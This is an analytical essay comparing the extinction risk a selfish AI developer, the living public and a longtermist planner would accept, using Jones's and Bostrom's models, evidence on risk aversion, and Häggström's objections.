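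However, most people who could decide on a frontier AI project have above-average incomes. Suppose the developer already consumes 100 times the US average, or $4 million a year, and success would multiply that consumption by another 100. With log utility, they would accept a risk of 30%, which is still about three times the social threshold. With γ at 2, their utility is already 6.99 out of a possible 7, so they would accept only 0.14%. The public would then accept about 54 times as much risk as the developer.

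| Curvature (γ) | Developer on average consumption, 100-fold gain | Developer at 100 times the average, another 100-fold gain | Public whose consumption doubles (present people only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | 88% | 12.1% |
| 1 | 43% | 30% | 10.4% |
| 1.5 | 23% | 2.3% | 8.9% |
| 2 | 14.2% | 0.14% | 7.7% |
| 3 | 7.7% | 0.0008% | 5.9% |

The rich developer and the public would both accept an extinction risk of a little under 10% when γ is about 1.24. When γ is higher, the developer is more cautious than the public, so a selfish billionaire in sole charge of the project would turn down gambles that most people would want to take.

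Similarly, in Jones's model, people with low consumption are much more willing than the rich to gamble with their lives for higher living standards. Someone on a quarter of average US consumption would accept a 13% risk to double it if γ is 1, and a 40% risk if γ is 2. This suggests that poor countries might want faster AI development than rich ones, if they could count on a share of the gains.

His claim about the rich doesn't always hold when the prize is proportional to what a person already has. With Jones's calibration, if γ is above about 0.83, a year of life becomes worth more years of consumption as people get richer, so the rich accept less risk for the same proportional gain. The reverse is true at lower values, and in the table the rich developer with a γ of 0.5 accepts more risk than the average one. For a fixed sum, such as $1 million, the rich always accept less risk.

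Jones has also suggested a reason AI founders might be less cautious than their wealth implies. He told SIEPR that the entrepreneurs designing AI systems may be much more tolerant of risk than the average person. His slides for the 2025 talk include the question "Maybe entrepreneurs are not very risk averse?" beside the 33% result for log utility. If the rich developer has a γ of 1 and the public has a γ of 2, their thresholds are 30% and 7.7% respectively, so the developer would again accept more risk than the public. People who found companies have shown they will take unusual risks with their money, but this is weaker evidence about risks to their lives.

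In the 2026 slides, Jones says that AI labs do not internalize the risks to everyone else. This is true at any curvature. Whether it makes a lab accept too much or too little risk depends on how much its decision-makers can still gain compared with the public.

Very rich people run AI companies, and people inside AI labs discuss extinction risks far above 0.14%. This would be hard to explain if founders were purely selfish, cared only about consumption and had a γ of 2. They may have a lower γ or want something other than consumption. They may also doubt the risks they quote, or expect a rival to build the same system if they stopped.

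### Which curvature fits the evidence

The value of a statistical life gives one test of γ, because the utility function predicts how the VSL should change with income. The VSL is proportional to u/u′. When consumption rises by 1%, u′ falls by γ percent and u rises by 1/v percent, so

income elasticity of the VSL = γ + 1/v.

With v at 6, a γ of 1 implies an elasticity of about 1.17, and a γ of 2 implies 2.17. An American who consumed twice the average would have a VSL a little over twice the average American's if γ were 1, and more than four times as high if γ were 2.

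Measured elasticities are mostly lower than this. Lashkari (2023), in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, takes them to be between 0.5 and 1, and calculates from this that γ should be between about 0.3 and 0.8. With γ below 1, utility would have no upper limit. If γ is 0.5, a developer with average consumption would accept a 75% risk of extinction for a 100-fold gain. Even the elasticities of 1.0 to 1.1 in most of the OECD's models imply a γ a little under 1.

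*The Value of a Statistical Life and the Coefficient of Relative Risk Aversion* (Kaplow, 2005) described this puzzle well before anyone applied it to AI. Kaplow observed that studies of individuals' attitudes to risk, especially in finance, often put γ above 1 and sometimes far above it. A high γ implies an equally high income elasticity of the VSL, but the estimates he cited from labour and product markets were only 0.5 to 0.6. He found even a γ below 1 difficult to reconcile with the evidence. By the formula above, an elasticity of 0.55 would require a γ of about 0.4.

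More recent work narrows the disagreement from the other side, by revising estimates downward. Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova (2025), in *Relative Risk Aversion*, collected 1,021 estimates of γ from 92 studies. They found that published estimates are too high on average because of publication bias, which means that some results are more likely to be published than others. Economists who build models also tend to choose values higher than the estimates support. After correcting for the bias, the three researchers found a mean of 1 in economic settings and between 2 and 7 in financial ones.

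A mean γ of 1 is close to what the OECD's elasticities imply, so there may not be much of a puzzle outside finance. But the financial estimates still imply a γ of 2 or more, and it isn't obvious which kind of evidence to use. The financial estimates come from people's willingness to hold risky investments, where a bad result means consuming somewhat less. The VSL comes from how people trade money against a risk of death, which is much closer to the developer's choice.

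Neither kind of evidence covers a change as large as the 100-fold increase that the developer in the example faces. An investor's consumption might change by a few percent in a bad year, and the workers in wage studies differ in income by perhaps a factor of ten. Jones's function assumes that one value of γ applies from poverty to extreme wealth, mainly because this makes the mathematics simple. People might be very reluctant to lose a tenth of their income, say because they have rent to pay, and still get considerable value from becoming 100 times richer.

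We can partly check the assumption by looking at what each γ implies about people who are much poorer or richer than the average American. If γ is 2, utility is 7 − 1/c, which is negative for anyone who consumes less than a seventh of the US average, or about $5,700 a year. A large share of the world's population lives on less than that, and they don't prefer to be dead. If γ is 3, the cut-off is about $11,100. If γ is 1 (log utility), it is only about $100 a year, which is much more plausible.

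A γ of 2 also implies that rich people value their safety implausibly highly. For someone who consumes $4 million a year, a year of life would be worth 699 times their annual consumption, or $2.8 billion. With 40 years left, their VSL would be about $112 billion, and they should be willing to pay $112,000 to avoid a one-in-a-million risk of death. Rich people who ski or fly in helicopters do not seem to value their safety this highly. With log utility, the same person would pay about $1,700, which is much more believable.

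These checks don't rule out a γ of 2 for modest changes around American incomes. But they suggest that the 0.14% threshold for the rich developer is too low, because it relies on the part of the curve where the function fits worst. Applying a γ of 2 to the whole world with a single ū has the same problem. The social thresholds in the table are for a public that lives at American standards, so they don't describe the billions of people who live below them.

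The arguments for a higher γ are partly about prudence. *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* (harsimony, 2024) defends bounded utility on the grounds that measured values of γ are around 1.5 and that log utility leads to very risky choices in finance. The second point refers to the Kelly criterion, the rule of choosing bets to maximise the expected logarithm of wealth. Investors who follow it can take on too much risk if they get the probabilities slightly wrong. This is a good reason for caution about extinction, where nobody knows the probabilities well, but it isn't evidence that a rich person's next million is worthless to them.

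The evidence seems to favour a γ of around 1, though 0.5 and 2 are also possible. An average person's threshold for a 100-fold gain is then probably in the tens of percent. The range is much wider for the already rich developer, whose threshold falls from 30% to 2.3% as γ rises from 1 to 1.5. The reversal begins at a γ of 1.24, well inside the plausible range, so we can't determine from the evidence on γ whether a rich, selfish developer would be more or less cautious than the public.

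### Power, fame and scientific achievement

So far the developer has cared only about consumption. Founders may also hope to be powerful, to be famous, or to have solved one of the great scientific problems. If they value these things separately from what money can buy, the ceiling on consumption does not limit how much they could gain from developing AI.

We can add rewards such as fame to the model as extra utility. For the rich developer with a γ of 2, success would raise utility from consumption only from 6.99 to 6.9999. If it also brought fame worth 0.1 units, their threshold would rise from 0.14% to 1.5%. An average American would lose 0.1 units if their consumption fell by 9%, so this is not an extravagant amount of fame. If success brought fame worth a full unit, the threshold would be 12.6%, and the developer would again accept more risk than the public's 7.7%.

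The reversal is therefore fragile. It disappears if the fame and power are worth about 0.57 units to the developer, which is what an average American would gain from consuming 2.3 times as much as they do now. Many ambitious people would probably value being the person who built the first superintelligent AI at least that highly. Someone already famous and powerful before the project began might value it less.

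Some of this prize comes at other people's expense. Only one team can be first, and one person can have more power over others only if the others have less. To the extent that fame and power are relative, they raise the private threshold without raising the social one. A scientific discovery can benefit everyone, but the credit for it still goes to a few people.

New medicines, foods and electronics might also raise the ceiling for everyone, which would mean a higher ū in the formula. Houlden mentions an argument by the economist Philip Trammell that people with unlimited wealth can live better lives now than they could have a thousand years ago, because there are better things to buy.

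Suppose AI led to new products that raised ū from 7 to 8 for rich and poor alike. The rich developer's threshold would then be 12.6%, the same as with a full unit of fame. If the public's consumption also doubled, its utility would rise from 6 to 7.5, so the social threshold, counting only people alive now, would be 20%. The public would still accept more risk than the developer, but 1.6 times as much instead of 54 times. These thresholds apply only if the new products would not arrive without the AI. If they would arrive somewhat later anyway, the benefit of taking the risk is smaller.

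Success could also take away what an AI researcher most enjoys. In *AI and Economic Growth*, Jones (2025) said that he gets utility from working out growth models at a whiteboard, and that he expects AI to replace him at this quickly. He wondered how he would find meaning afterwards, and tentatively answered that people would still enjoy learning and improving themselves, much as chess is more popular than ever although a phone can beat the world's best player. Someone who mainly wants to make discoveries would have a lower U1 if AI made all the later ones, so less risk would be worth accepting.

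Fame also has a weakness as a reason to risk extinction, because the developer's fame depends on humanity's survival just as much as their fortune does. Soldiers and explorers who risk death for glory can expect the survivors to remember them, but a developer whose AI kills everyone leaves nobody to admire the attempt. The many historical cases of people who died for glory are therefore weaker evidence about this gamble than they seem. Additional years of life also depend on survival, but they lose value more slowly than additional consumption, and an AI that could deliver infinite wealth could probably provide some extra years too.

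## How longer life and the option of waiting change the threshold

The 4.9% threshold for 10% growth at a γ of 2 applies to an AI that makes people richer without helping them live longer. Jones also considers an AI that halves the yearly risk of death, from 1% to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The highest acceptable extinction risk then rises to 29%.

| Curvature (γ) | 10% growth, mortality unchanged | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
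|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 27% |

These social thresholds account for future people only through the discount rate, and a selfish person with an average share of the benefits would choose the same thresholds.

### Why extra years count for more than extra money

A person's lifetime utility depends on how good each year is and how many years there are. If γ is 2, utility has a ceiling, so money can raise an average American's lifetime total by at most a sixth. Adding years raises the total without such a limit. With constant consumption and no discounting, twice as many years are worth twice as much, and a person should accept up to a 50% risk of death to get them. Jones explains this by saying that lower mortality is "in the same units" as extinction risk. Extinction takes away years of life and a cure for cancer adds them, so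 we can compare the two without knowing how much people value extra wealth.

Jones's threshold is 29% rather than 50% mainly because his planner discounts the future. At a 1% discount rate, the second century of life counts for much less than the first, so halving mortality raises lifetime utility by only about a third.

With γ at 2, his formula implies that faster growth alone justifies a 4.9% risk, while halved mortality alone, with growth staying at 2%, justifies about 26%. Most of the 29% therefore comes from longer life.

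Longer life also removes most of the reversal in which rich developers accept less risk than the public. More wealth adds almost nothing to a rich developer's welfare, but another hundred years of life would still be valuable. In the earlier example with a γ of 2, the rich developer would accept a risk of only 0.14%, compared with the public's 7.7%. If success also halves everyone's mortality, and everyone discounts the future at 1% a year, the developer's threshold is 25% and the public's is 31%, counting only present people. The public would then accept 1.2 times as much risk as the developer, instead of 54 times as much.

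### A choice between now and never

In his first model, Bostrom counts only years of life. The average person alive today has about 40 years left, which is roughly global life expectancy (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). He assumes that a successful superintelligence would provide medicine that keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. At that risk, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years (1/0.0007).

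Suppose that the only options are to launch the AI now or never to launch it, and that launching has a probability x of killing everyone immediately. Launching gives people a longer expected life if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which means that x must be below 97%. This is the threshold rule from the beginning of the report with years in place of utility, since 1 − 40/1,400 is 97%.

If success added only 20 years, the threshold would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. Bostrom also considers the possibility that success makes life better. If life after success is twice as good, the threshold rises to 67%, and if it is ten times as good, to 93%. These are very large improvements under Jones's utility function. With a γ of 1, an average American's consumption would have to rise about 400-fold to make a year twice as good, and with a γ of 2, no amount of consumption would be enough. But better health could also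 improve a year, especially for people who are old or ill.

The 97% threshold also assumes that a person's thousandth year is worth as much as their next one. Bostrom doubts that most people see it this way, because he thinks few would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them. A typical estimate from health economics is that the value people place on length of life rises with the number of years to the power of about 0.74. By that measure, 1,400 years are worth about 14 times as much as 40 years, instead of 35 times. The threshold for doubling one's remaining lifespan is then 40%, so people would be right to refuse the coin flip, which carries a 50% risk of death. But the threshold for 1,400 years is still 93%.

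Discounting matters much more. At a discount rate of 3%, a year of life that comes 50 years from now counts for less than a quarter of a year now, and the later centuries count for almost nothing. Write m0 for a person's hazard (their probability per year of dying) without the AI, m1 for their hazard after a successful launch, and ρ for the discount rate. If the hazard is constant, the discounted value of a life is 1/(m + ρ), and the formulas in Bostrom's appendices give

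threshold = 1 − (m1 + ρ) / (m0 + ρ).

Someone who expects to live another 40 years has an annual risk of death of about 1/40, or 2.5%. At a discount rate of 3%, their remaining life is worth 1/(0.025 + 0.03), or about 18 discounted years, and a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33. The threshold is therefore 44%, less than half of what it was without discounting. It rises to 61% at a discount rate of 1.5% and falls to 32% at 5%.

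### Older developers accept more risk

A selfish person with fewer years left to live would lose less in an extinction, so they would accept a higher risk of one. At the 3% discount rate, the threshold is 34% for someone with 60 years left, 44% with 40 years and 62% with 20 years. A selfish founder in their sixties would accept nearly twice as much risk as a selfish engineer in their twenties, even if both expected the same benefits from success.

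Bostrom expects the same of people who are seriously ill or whose lives are going badly. He adds that an old person who loves a grandchild might prefer a later launch than would be best for them alone, because the grandchild can wait longer. A self-interested developer, by definition, would not take other people's interests into account in this way.

These thresholds assume that a person with 40 years left has the same 1-in-40 chance of dying every year, but most people with 40 years left will die in old age. At the opposite extreme, a person certain to live exactly 40 more years would be giving up more good years in the near future, so their threshold would be 28% instead of 44%. With exactly 60 years left it would be about 15%, and with exactly 20 it would be 54%. Real people are somewhere between the two extremes, so age probably matters more than a constant chance of dying implies.

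### When it is possible to launch later

So far we have assumed that the developer must launch now or never, but they could also keep working on safety and launch later at a lower risk. Jones acknowledges in his conclusion that it may be best to delay until the risk cannot fall any further, and that calculations like his apply from then on. In Bostrom's surgery analogy, the patient can put off the operation until a more skilful surgeon is available, but might die of heart disease while waiting.

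A simple model from 2021, which Bostrom cites, gives a rule for when to stop waiting. Some notation:

- p is the probability that a launch today would cause extinction.
- k is the fraction by which safety work reduces p each year.
- h is the hazard that the decision-maker faces while waiting.

The model assumes that a successful launch ends this hazard, and that the decision-maker cares only about reaching that point alive. If they wait for a short time, the probability that a launch succeeds rises at a rate of k × p per year. But there is a probability h per year that they will not survive to see the launch, and that launch would have succeeded with probability 1 − p. Waiting therefore costs h × (1 − p) per year. They should wait as long as k × p is larger than h × (1 − p), and launch when the two are equal:

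p = h / (h + k).

Suppose that safety work reduces the launch risk by 10% a year. For humanity as a whole, h is the yearly probability of extinction from other causes, such as engineered pandemics. If h is 0.1%, humanity should launch when the risk has fallen to about 1%. This social threshold includes future people, since the aim is for humanity to survive and reach its potential.

A person with 40 years left has a 2.5% annual risk of death, so they should launch at an extinction risk of 20%. A person with 15 years left has a 6.7% annual risk of death and should launch at an extinction risk of 40%. Both people benefit from the same safety work as humanity does, but each is far more likely to die in any given year than humanity is to go extinct.

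The option of waiting lowers the threshold of a person with 40 years left from 97% to 20%. The threshold remains 97% if the risk will never fall. A person facing a permanent 50% risk should launch, because their only alternative is to die at the usual age. If the risk instead falls by 10% a year, the same person should wait about nine years.

The 20% does depend on success nearly ending ordinary death. Bostrom's appendices contain a more general formula, which in the notation used here is

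p = (m0 − m1) / (m0 + ρ + k).

If k is zero, this becomes the now-or-never threshold. With 1,400 years of life after success, no discounting and a k of 10%, the threshold is 19% for the person with 40 years left, almost the same as under the simpler rule. But if success would extend their remaining life only from 40 years to 60, the threshold is 6.7%. A developer who expects AI to bring good but ordinary medical progress should therefore wait until the risk is much lower.

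The table compares the thresholds for people of different ages, assuming 1,400 years of life after success.

| Years left without the AI | Now or never, no discounting | Now or never, 3% discount rate | Able to wait, no discounting | Able to wait, 3% discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 96% | 34% | 14% | 11% |
| 40 | 97% | 44% | 19% | 16% |
| 20 | 99% | 62% | 33% | 27% |
| 15 | 99% | 68% | 40% | 34% |

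The 40-year row describes a selfish developer of average age. It also describes a planner who counts only people now alive, because the average person would gain or lose as many years as this developer. So if everyone would receive the longer life, the developer's selfishness makes almost no difference to the threshold compared with this planner's. Both would accept a 20% risk, far above the 1% that is best for humanity's survival.

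All the thresholds for people who can wait are probably too high, because the constant hazard of 2.5% overstates how many people die during a short delay. In a population of 8.2 billion, it would mean about 560,000 deaths a day, but the actual number, given in Bostrom's introduction, is 170,000. That is a yearly hazard of about 0.76%, and the rule h/(h + k) then gives a threshold of 7% for the planner who counts only living people. A healthy developer in their thirties might have a hazard of 0.2%, which gives a threshold of 2%. Both thresholds would rise during a long wait, as the people now alive grew older, but at the start the planner should be considerably more patient than the table suggests, and the young developer should be more patient than the planner.

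### When sharing safety research could backfire

Under the 2021 model, publishing a safety technique could lead a selfish developer to launch too early. If selfish developers launch at a 20% extinction risk and humanity would do best to wait for 1%, a technique that lowers the risk to somewhere between the two could make launching attractive to a selfish developer while the risk is still too high for humanity. The selfish actor might also be a government, which could fear its own destruction in a nuclear war more than it fears human extinction.

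Suppose the launch risk is 25%, and a new technique reduces it to 15%. A developer with a threshold of 20% now launches immediately. Without the technique, the developer would have waited a little over two years, until ordinary safety progress of 10% a year brought the risk down to 20%, and then launched. Publishing the technique therefore lowers the probability of extinction from 20% to 15%.

On these numbers, publication makes things worse only if there is more than about a one in four chance that something would stop the developer during those two years. For instance, a government might pass a law, or a more careful group might take control of the technology and wait until the risk was 1%. The warning is therefore strongest when people expect safeguards soon, and weak when the developer will launch in any case.

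### How long Bostrom's models wait

Bostrom calculates the best delay for many combinations of starting risk and safety progress. The results below come from a version with a 3% discount rate, in which life after success is twice as good as it is now and extra years gradually lose value.

| Yearly fall in launch risk | Best delay if the risk starts at 20% | Best delay if it starts at 50% | Best delay if it starts at 80% | Risk at launch if it starts at 50% |
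|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | None | Never launch | 50% |
| 1% | 4 days | 4.4 years | 31.7 years | 48% |
| 10% | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years | 21% |
| 50% | 2.3 years | 3.6 years | 4.2 years | 4.2% |
| 90% | 1.2 years | 1.6 years | 1.8 years | 1.3% |

Most of the optimal delays are short, either because safety research is so fast that the risk is soon low, or because it is so slow that waiting achieves little while people die. Long delays are best only when the starting risk is high and safety research is slow but still makes some progress.

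A short delay can end in a launch at low or high risk, depending on the rate of progress. With progress of 50% a year, the person launches at a risk of about 4%. With progress of 1% a year, the person waits 4.4 years and then accepts a 48% chance that everyone dies.

A higher discount rate can lengthen or shorten the best delay. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, ignoring the diminishing value of extra years. If life after success is longer but no better, raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 5% lengthens the best delay from 10.4 to 12.5 years, because the distant centuries count for less. If life after success is also twice as good, the same change shortens the delay from 7.7 to 5.7 years, because a more impatient person is less willing to wait for the better life to begin.

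A better life can shorten the delay only up to a limit. With a discount rate of 3% and safety progress of 10% a year, even an infinitely good life would justify an immediate launch only if the risk was below about 35%. Above that, the person does better to wait, because waiting improves their chance of reaching that life.

Bostrom expects safety progress to be fastest just after developers have built a system capable enough to launch, because they can then study the real system in a controlled setting and perhaps use it to help with the research. In one of his scenarios, such a system is five years away and safety work reduces the risk by 5% a year until then. Once the system exists, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months and 25% a year for the next year, after which progress slows again. The best pause after the system exists is 1.3 years if a launch today would have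 a 50% risk, and under four months if it would have a 5% risk.

If the planner can also speed up development, the best choice in the 50% case is to skip all five years of it and then pause for 1.3 years. This is the basis for Bostrom's slogan "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means building the system quickly and then taking time before deploying it fully. We calculate from the same figures that the launch risk would be about 26%, compared with 20% if development had taken the full five years. The planner accepts the extra 6 percentage points so that people get the benefits five years sooner.

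Tests that reveal how dangerous a system is can lengthen or shorten the pause. In the five-year scenario, when the planner starts out very unsure of the risk, testing raises the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. In another scenario, good test results lead to earlier launches on average, and the risk at launch rises from 15.4% to 16.9%. The planner does better with the tests in both cases, because they can launch quickly after good results and wait after bad ones. As Bostrom notes, the tests help only if the people in charge are willing to let the results change their decision.

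He does not treat any of this as a policy recommendation. Nobody controls the launch date the way the model's planner does, and a badly designed pause could drive development into secret programmes or turn into a permanent ban.

### Objections and replies

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom calls this kind of acceleration abhorrent under present circumstances. He objects that Bostrom counts only people alive today, after spending years helping to persuade others that future generations matter. Bostrom says openly that he has set future people aside, but Haggstrom regards this as a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom publish an argument for speed and then disown the conclusion when someone criticises it.

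Haggstrom also doubts that the model describes what living people want. He expects that most ordinary people, if asked what chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept in return for living to 1,000, would think the question was crazy rather than answer 95% or even 1%. He considers it a form of paternalism to launch anyway on the grounds that they are confused about their own interests. He also complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. He concedes that requiring everyone on Earth to agree may be too much to ask, since it would amount to a ban, but he thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree first.

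Bostrom answered similar complaints from readers in the online discussion of his paper. He said he was not defending the person-affecting view as correct, but that its implications were worth working out because it might be one part of a more plausible view. He agreed that the model omits some of people's preferences. When a reader objected that the surgery analogy ignored the patient's wishes, he replied that a patient normally makes the final decision and can still benefit from an analysis of the tradeoffs.

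This seems a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it supports Haggstrom's view that we shouldn't use the result to decide what society ought to do. A threshold for average life expectancy isn't evidence that anyone has agreed to the risk. But none of these objections lowers the private threshold, because a self-interested developer ignores future people and doesn't ask for consent. If they want to live for 1,400 years, they also don't care that most people find the idea strange.

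Another reader objected to the 97% figure. Bostrom mentions in a footnote that the probability of doom can also be read as the expected fraction of people who die. The first model then implies that it would be worth killing 97% of people for certain to give the other 3% a life of 1,400 years, which almost everyone would find monstrous. The reader said the original gamble is arguably worse for anyone who cares even slightly about future generations, because the surviving 3% could have descendants, whereas extinction would leave nobody to have them.

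Bostrom replied that the first model shows only that launching would raise life expectancy if the risk is below 97%. It was never meant to show that a risk that high is acceptable, and it leaves out the diminishing value of extra years and how benefits are distributed. He added that killing a random part of the population may be wrong in a way that allowing technology to advance is not, even if the expected number of deaths is the same. Such killing would also leave people with very unequal lifespans, which some people object to even when everyone had the same chance beforehand.

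The reader answered that the problem remains at lower percentages. In Bostrom's model without discounting, a starting risk of 50% that falls by 5% a year leads to a launch at 32%, and killing 32% of people for the benefit of the rest would be monstrous too. I think the reader is right that the later models don't avoid the comparison. Jones acknowledges that his model also equates a 10% chance of extinction with the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person has a 10% chance of dying either way. He notes that many people don't see the two as equally bad, and that accounting for their view could lower the threshold.

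The two are equivalent for a self-interested developer, so the comparison illustrates how little we can learn from a private threshold about what is right.

The extra years may also never arrive, because curing ageing could be harder than Bostrom assumes, even for a superintelligence. Suppose the developer sees only a 10% chance that success would bring 1,400 years of life, and otherwise expects the usual 40. In the now-or-never model without discounting, the threshold falls from 97% to 77%, because a 10% chance of so many years is still worth a lot. With a 3% discount rate, it falls from 44% to about 7%. The high thresholds are therefore fairly robust for someone who values the distant future as much as the present, but not for someone with an ordinary discount rate.

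Medical progress might also provide the extra years without superintelligence. Several readers complained that Bostrom treats this as a side case, although it's the obvious alternative for someone who wants to live longer. He does argue that if we became confident that ageing would slow by 90% within five years, a 50-year delay would lead to fewer deaths than a 10-year delay would now, and it might be best to launch much later. In the five-year scenario with a 50% starting risk, the best pause lengthens from 1.3 to 6.3 years if mortality falls to the post-launch level before launch. But he doesn't estimate how likely such progress is, and the best delay depends heavily on that, both for people now alive and for a selfish developer. Such a developer would have good reason to fund research on ageing and wait for the results.

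Even if the treatment worked, it might not reach everyone. So far the average developer and the planner who counts only living people have had similar thresholds because the developer and everyone else alive would receive the same longer life. Suppose the treatment reaches only the developer and a tenth of the world's population, while everyone else lives for the usual 40 years. In the now-or-never model with a 3% discount rate, the developer's threshold is still 44%, but the social threshold for present people drops to about 7%, because nine-tenths of them would face the risk with no prospect of a longer life. The developer would then accept about six times as much risk as is best for the people now alive.

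## What society counts that the developer leaves out

Even if the treatment for ageing reached everyone alive, a planner who also counts later generations could want far less risk than the developer.

In the earlier example, success doubles the public's consumption. With a γ of 2, this raises each person's utility from 6 to 6.5, and the social threshold is 7.7% if only present people count. Counting future people could add 100 populations of today's size, which is about as many people as would live over the next 7,000 years if the population stayed constant. If someone would develop the technology later at no risk anyway, these future people would have a utility of 6.5 whether or not the developer launches now, unless everyone dies.

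For each person alive today, launching gives an expected total of (1 − p) × 101 × 6.5, and not launching gives 6 + 100 × 6.5. The two are equal when

p* = 0.5 / (101 × 6.5) = 0.076%,

or about 1 in 1,300. The gain is the same as before, because only present people benefit from launching early, but there are now 101 populations to lose instead of one. A self-interested developer whose own consumption would double still has a threshold of 7.7%, so they would accept 101 times as much risk as is best for society.

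The social threshold depends heavily on how many people would live in the future. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) cites a conservative estimate of 10^16 future humans on this planet. That is about 1.2 million times the number alive today, and it would lower the threshold to roughly 1 in 16 million. But if other dangers had a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year, humanity would last another 1,000 years on average. Only about 14 times as many people as are alive today would then be born, and the threshold would be about 0.5%.

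### How much delay a safer launch is worth

The largest estimates of the future population assume that people settle other star systems. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) considered the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own and contains about 10^13 stars. If each star could support 10^10 people, each second of delay in settling them would lose more than ten trillion potential lives. If the inhabitants were simulated minds running on computers, the loss would be about 10^29 potential lives per second.

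This looks like an argument for developing technology as fast as possible, but Bostrom drew the opposite conclusion. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that we could realistically cause would last for years or decades. A delay therefore wastes a minute fraction of the future, and a catastrophe loses all of it. He concluded that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. (Existential risk includes extinction and anything else that would permanently and drastically limit humanity's potential.)

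At that exchange rate, launching one year sooner justifies an extra risk of at most one in a billion. A selfish developer who is healthy and in their thirties has about a 0.2% chance of dying during a year of waiting. If nearly all the value of their life would come after a successful launch, they should accept up to about 0.2 percentage points of extra risk to avoid that year, which is two million times the one-in-a-billion limit.

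Bostrom's argument requires that we add up people's welfare however many people there are, count people who do not yet exist, and don't discount the future much. In the same paper, he worked out what follows if only people alive today count. Extinction would then cut about 40 years from each of their lives, which he compared to other great tragedies such as poverty and disease. If some of them could survive long enough to benefit from very advanced technology, a planner would have to balance the risk of a catastrophe against the risk that they die of old age first. His 2026 models calculate this tradeoff.

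The person-affecting view leaves out almost everyone who would be born later, even if the birth rate stays the same. A decision as large as launching a powerful AI would change when people conceive their children, and a different sperm or egg produces a different person. Those born after a launch would therefore mostly be different people from those born without one, so the decision makes hardly any particular future person better or worse off. Bostrom mentions foetuses as an exception.

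Some people find it absurd to give future people full weight, because present people then hardly matter. At Bostrom's exchange rate, a planner would wait 50 years to remove an extra risk of 1 in 20 million, although most people now alive would die in the meantime. The LessWrong commenter MatthewJBar opposes regulation that would delay medical progress, arguing that the delay could cause billions of deaths, but admits that the case for acceleration depends largely on the risk being low. Someone who counts only present people can accept a much higher risk than a longtermist, but still needs to know how high the risk is.

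### When future people raise the threshold

Counting future people can also make a higher risk acceptable. To test a planner who gives the future much more weight, Jones lowers the discount rate net of births from 1% to −0.45%. The new rate is negative because births, before subtracting deaths, add people faster than discounting reduces their weight. The table shows the highest acceptable extinction risk for an AI that immediately provides infinite consumption.

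| Curvature (γ) | Mortality unchanged, baseline discounting | Mortality unchanged, less discounting | Mortality halved, baseline discounting | Mortality halved, less discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 93% | 91% | 95% | 99% |
| 2 | 7.1% | 3.1% | 30% | 91% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 0.9% | 27% | 91% |

If AI makes people richer without helping them live longer, giving more weight to the future lowers the threshold. When γ is above 1, the threshold falls to zero in the limit where the planner doesn't discount the future at all, because ordinary growth would make later generations rich anyway. After a century of growth at 2% a year, someone with a γ of 2 would have 98% of the utility that infinite consumption could provide. AI could therefore add very little to those generations' utility, while extinction would eliminate all of it.

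Halving the mortality rate has the opposite effect because Jones assumes it would never happen without the AI. The planner's effective discount rate, including mortality, is 0.55% without the AI and 0.05% with it. The value of the future is inversely proportional to this rate, so the future is worth 11 times as much with the AI. The planner would therefore accept an extinction risk of up to 1 − 1/11, or about 91%, even before counting the gain from higher consumption.

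Much of that elevenfold increase comes from a larger population. Jones holds the birth rate constant, so halving the death rate permanently raises population growth by half a percentage point a year. Starting from a constant population of 8.2 billion, this would lead to about 1.2 trillion people after 1,000 years. Jones also gives a simpler example in which the number of births each year stays the same and each person lives twice as long. The population then doubles only once, and a planner who doesn't discount the future would accept a risk of up to 50%. He uses this example to show that the result doesn't require endless population growth. The result does still hold qualitatively, but the 50% threshold is much lower than the 91% threshold with continued growth.

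Counting future people lowers the threshold when waiting only postpones the gain, because they would receive it either way. If waiting forfeits the gain forever, they lose it too, and counting them no longer favours waiting. In the doubling example, if turning down the project meant that nobody would ever get the technology, the 100 future populations would gain from the project in the same proportion as present people, and the threshold would return to 7.7%.

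Nobody knows whether a project turned down now could go ahead later. The next table repeats the illustrative calculation for different chances that refusal is permanent, and compares each result with the private threshold of 7.7%.

| Chance that refusing now means never getting the technology | Social threshold (including 100 future populations) | Private threshold / social threshold |
|---|---|---|
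| 0% | 0.08% | 101 |
| 1% | 0.15% | 50 |
| 10% | 0.84% | 9 |
| 50% | 3.9% | 2 |
| 100% | 7.7% | 1 |

Even a 10% chance that refusal is permanent raises the social threshold elevenfold, so a longtermist has reason to care a lot about whether a pause could end. One respondent to *Quick polls on AGI doom*, an informal poll on the Effective Altruism Forum, worried that a pause might last until falling birth rates led to population and economic collapse, and that humanity would then never settle the universe. On these numbers, though, a temporary pause is much more attractive than a permanent ban, and a planner who could guarantee that a pause would end should accept very little extinction risk to avoid it.

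AI might also protect future people from other causes of extinction. Häggström discusses the "Faust parameter", the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's term for the highest probability of extinction a person would accept from continued AI development. Aaronson put his own at 2%, partly because he hoped AI would save humanity from other threats. For someone who cares only about whether humanity survives, a 2% risk from AI is worth taking if the AI would reduce other extinction risks by more than 2 percentage points.

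The acceptable risk here also depends on whether the alternative to launching now is launching later or never. If other dangers have a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year, they will eventually do so unless something reduces them, so a very high AI risk would be justified if the choice were between now and never. But if humanity could have a completely safe AI in 20 years, the risk from waiting would be only about 2%, and Aaronson's figure would be about right.

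### Selfishness compared with concern for the future

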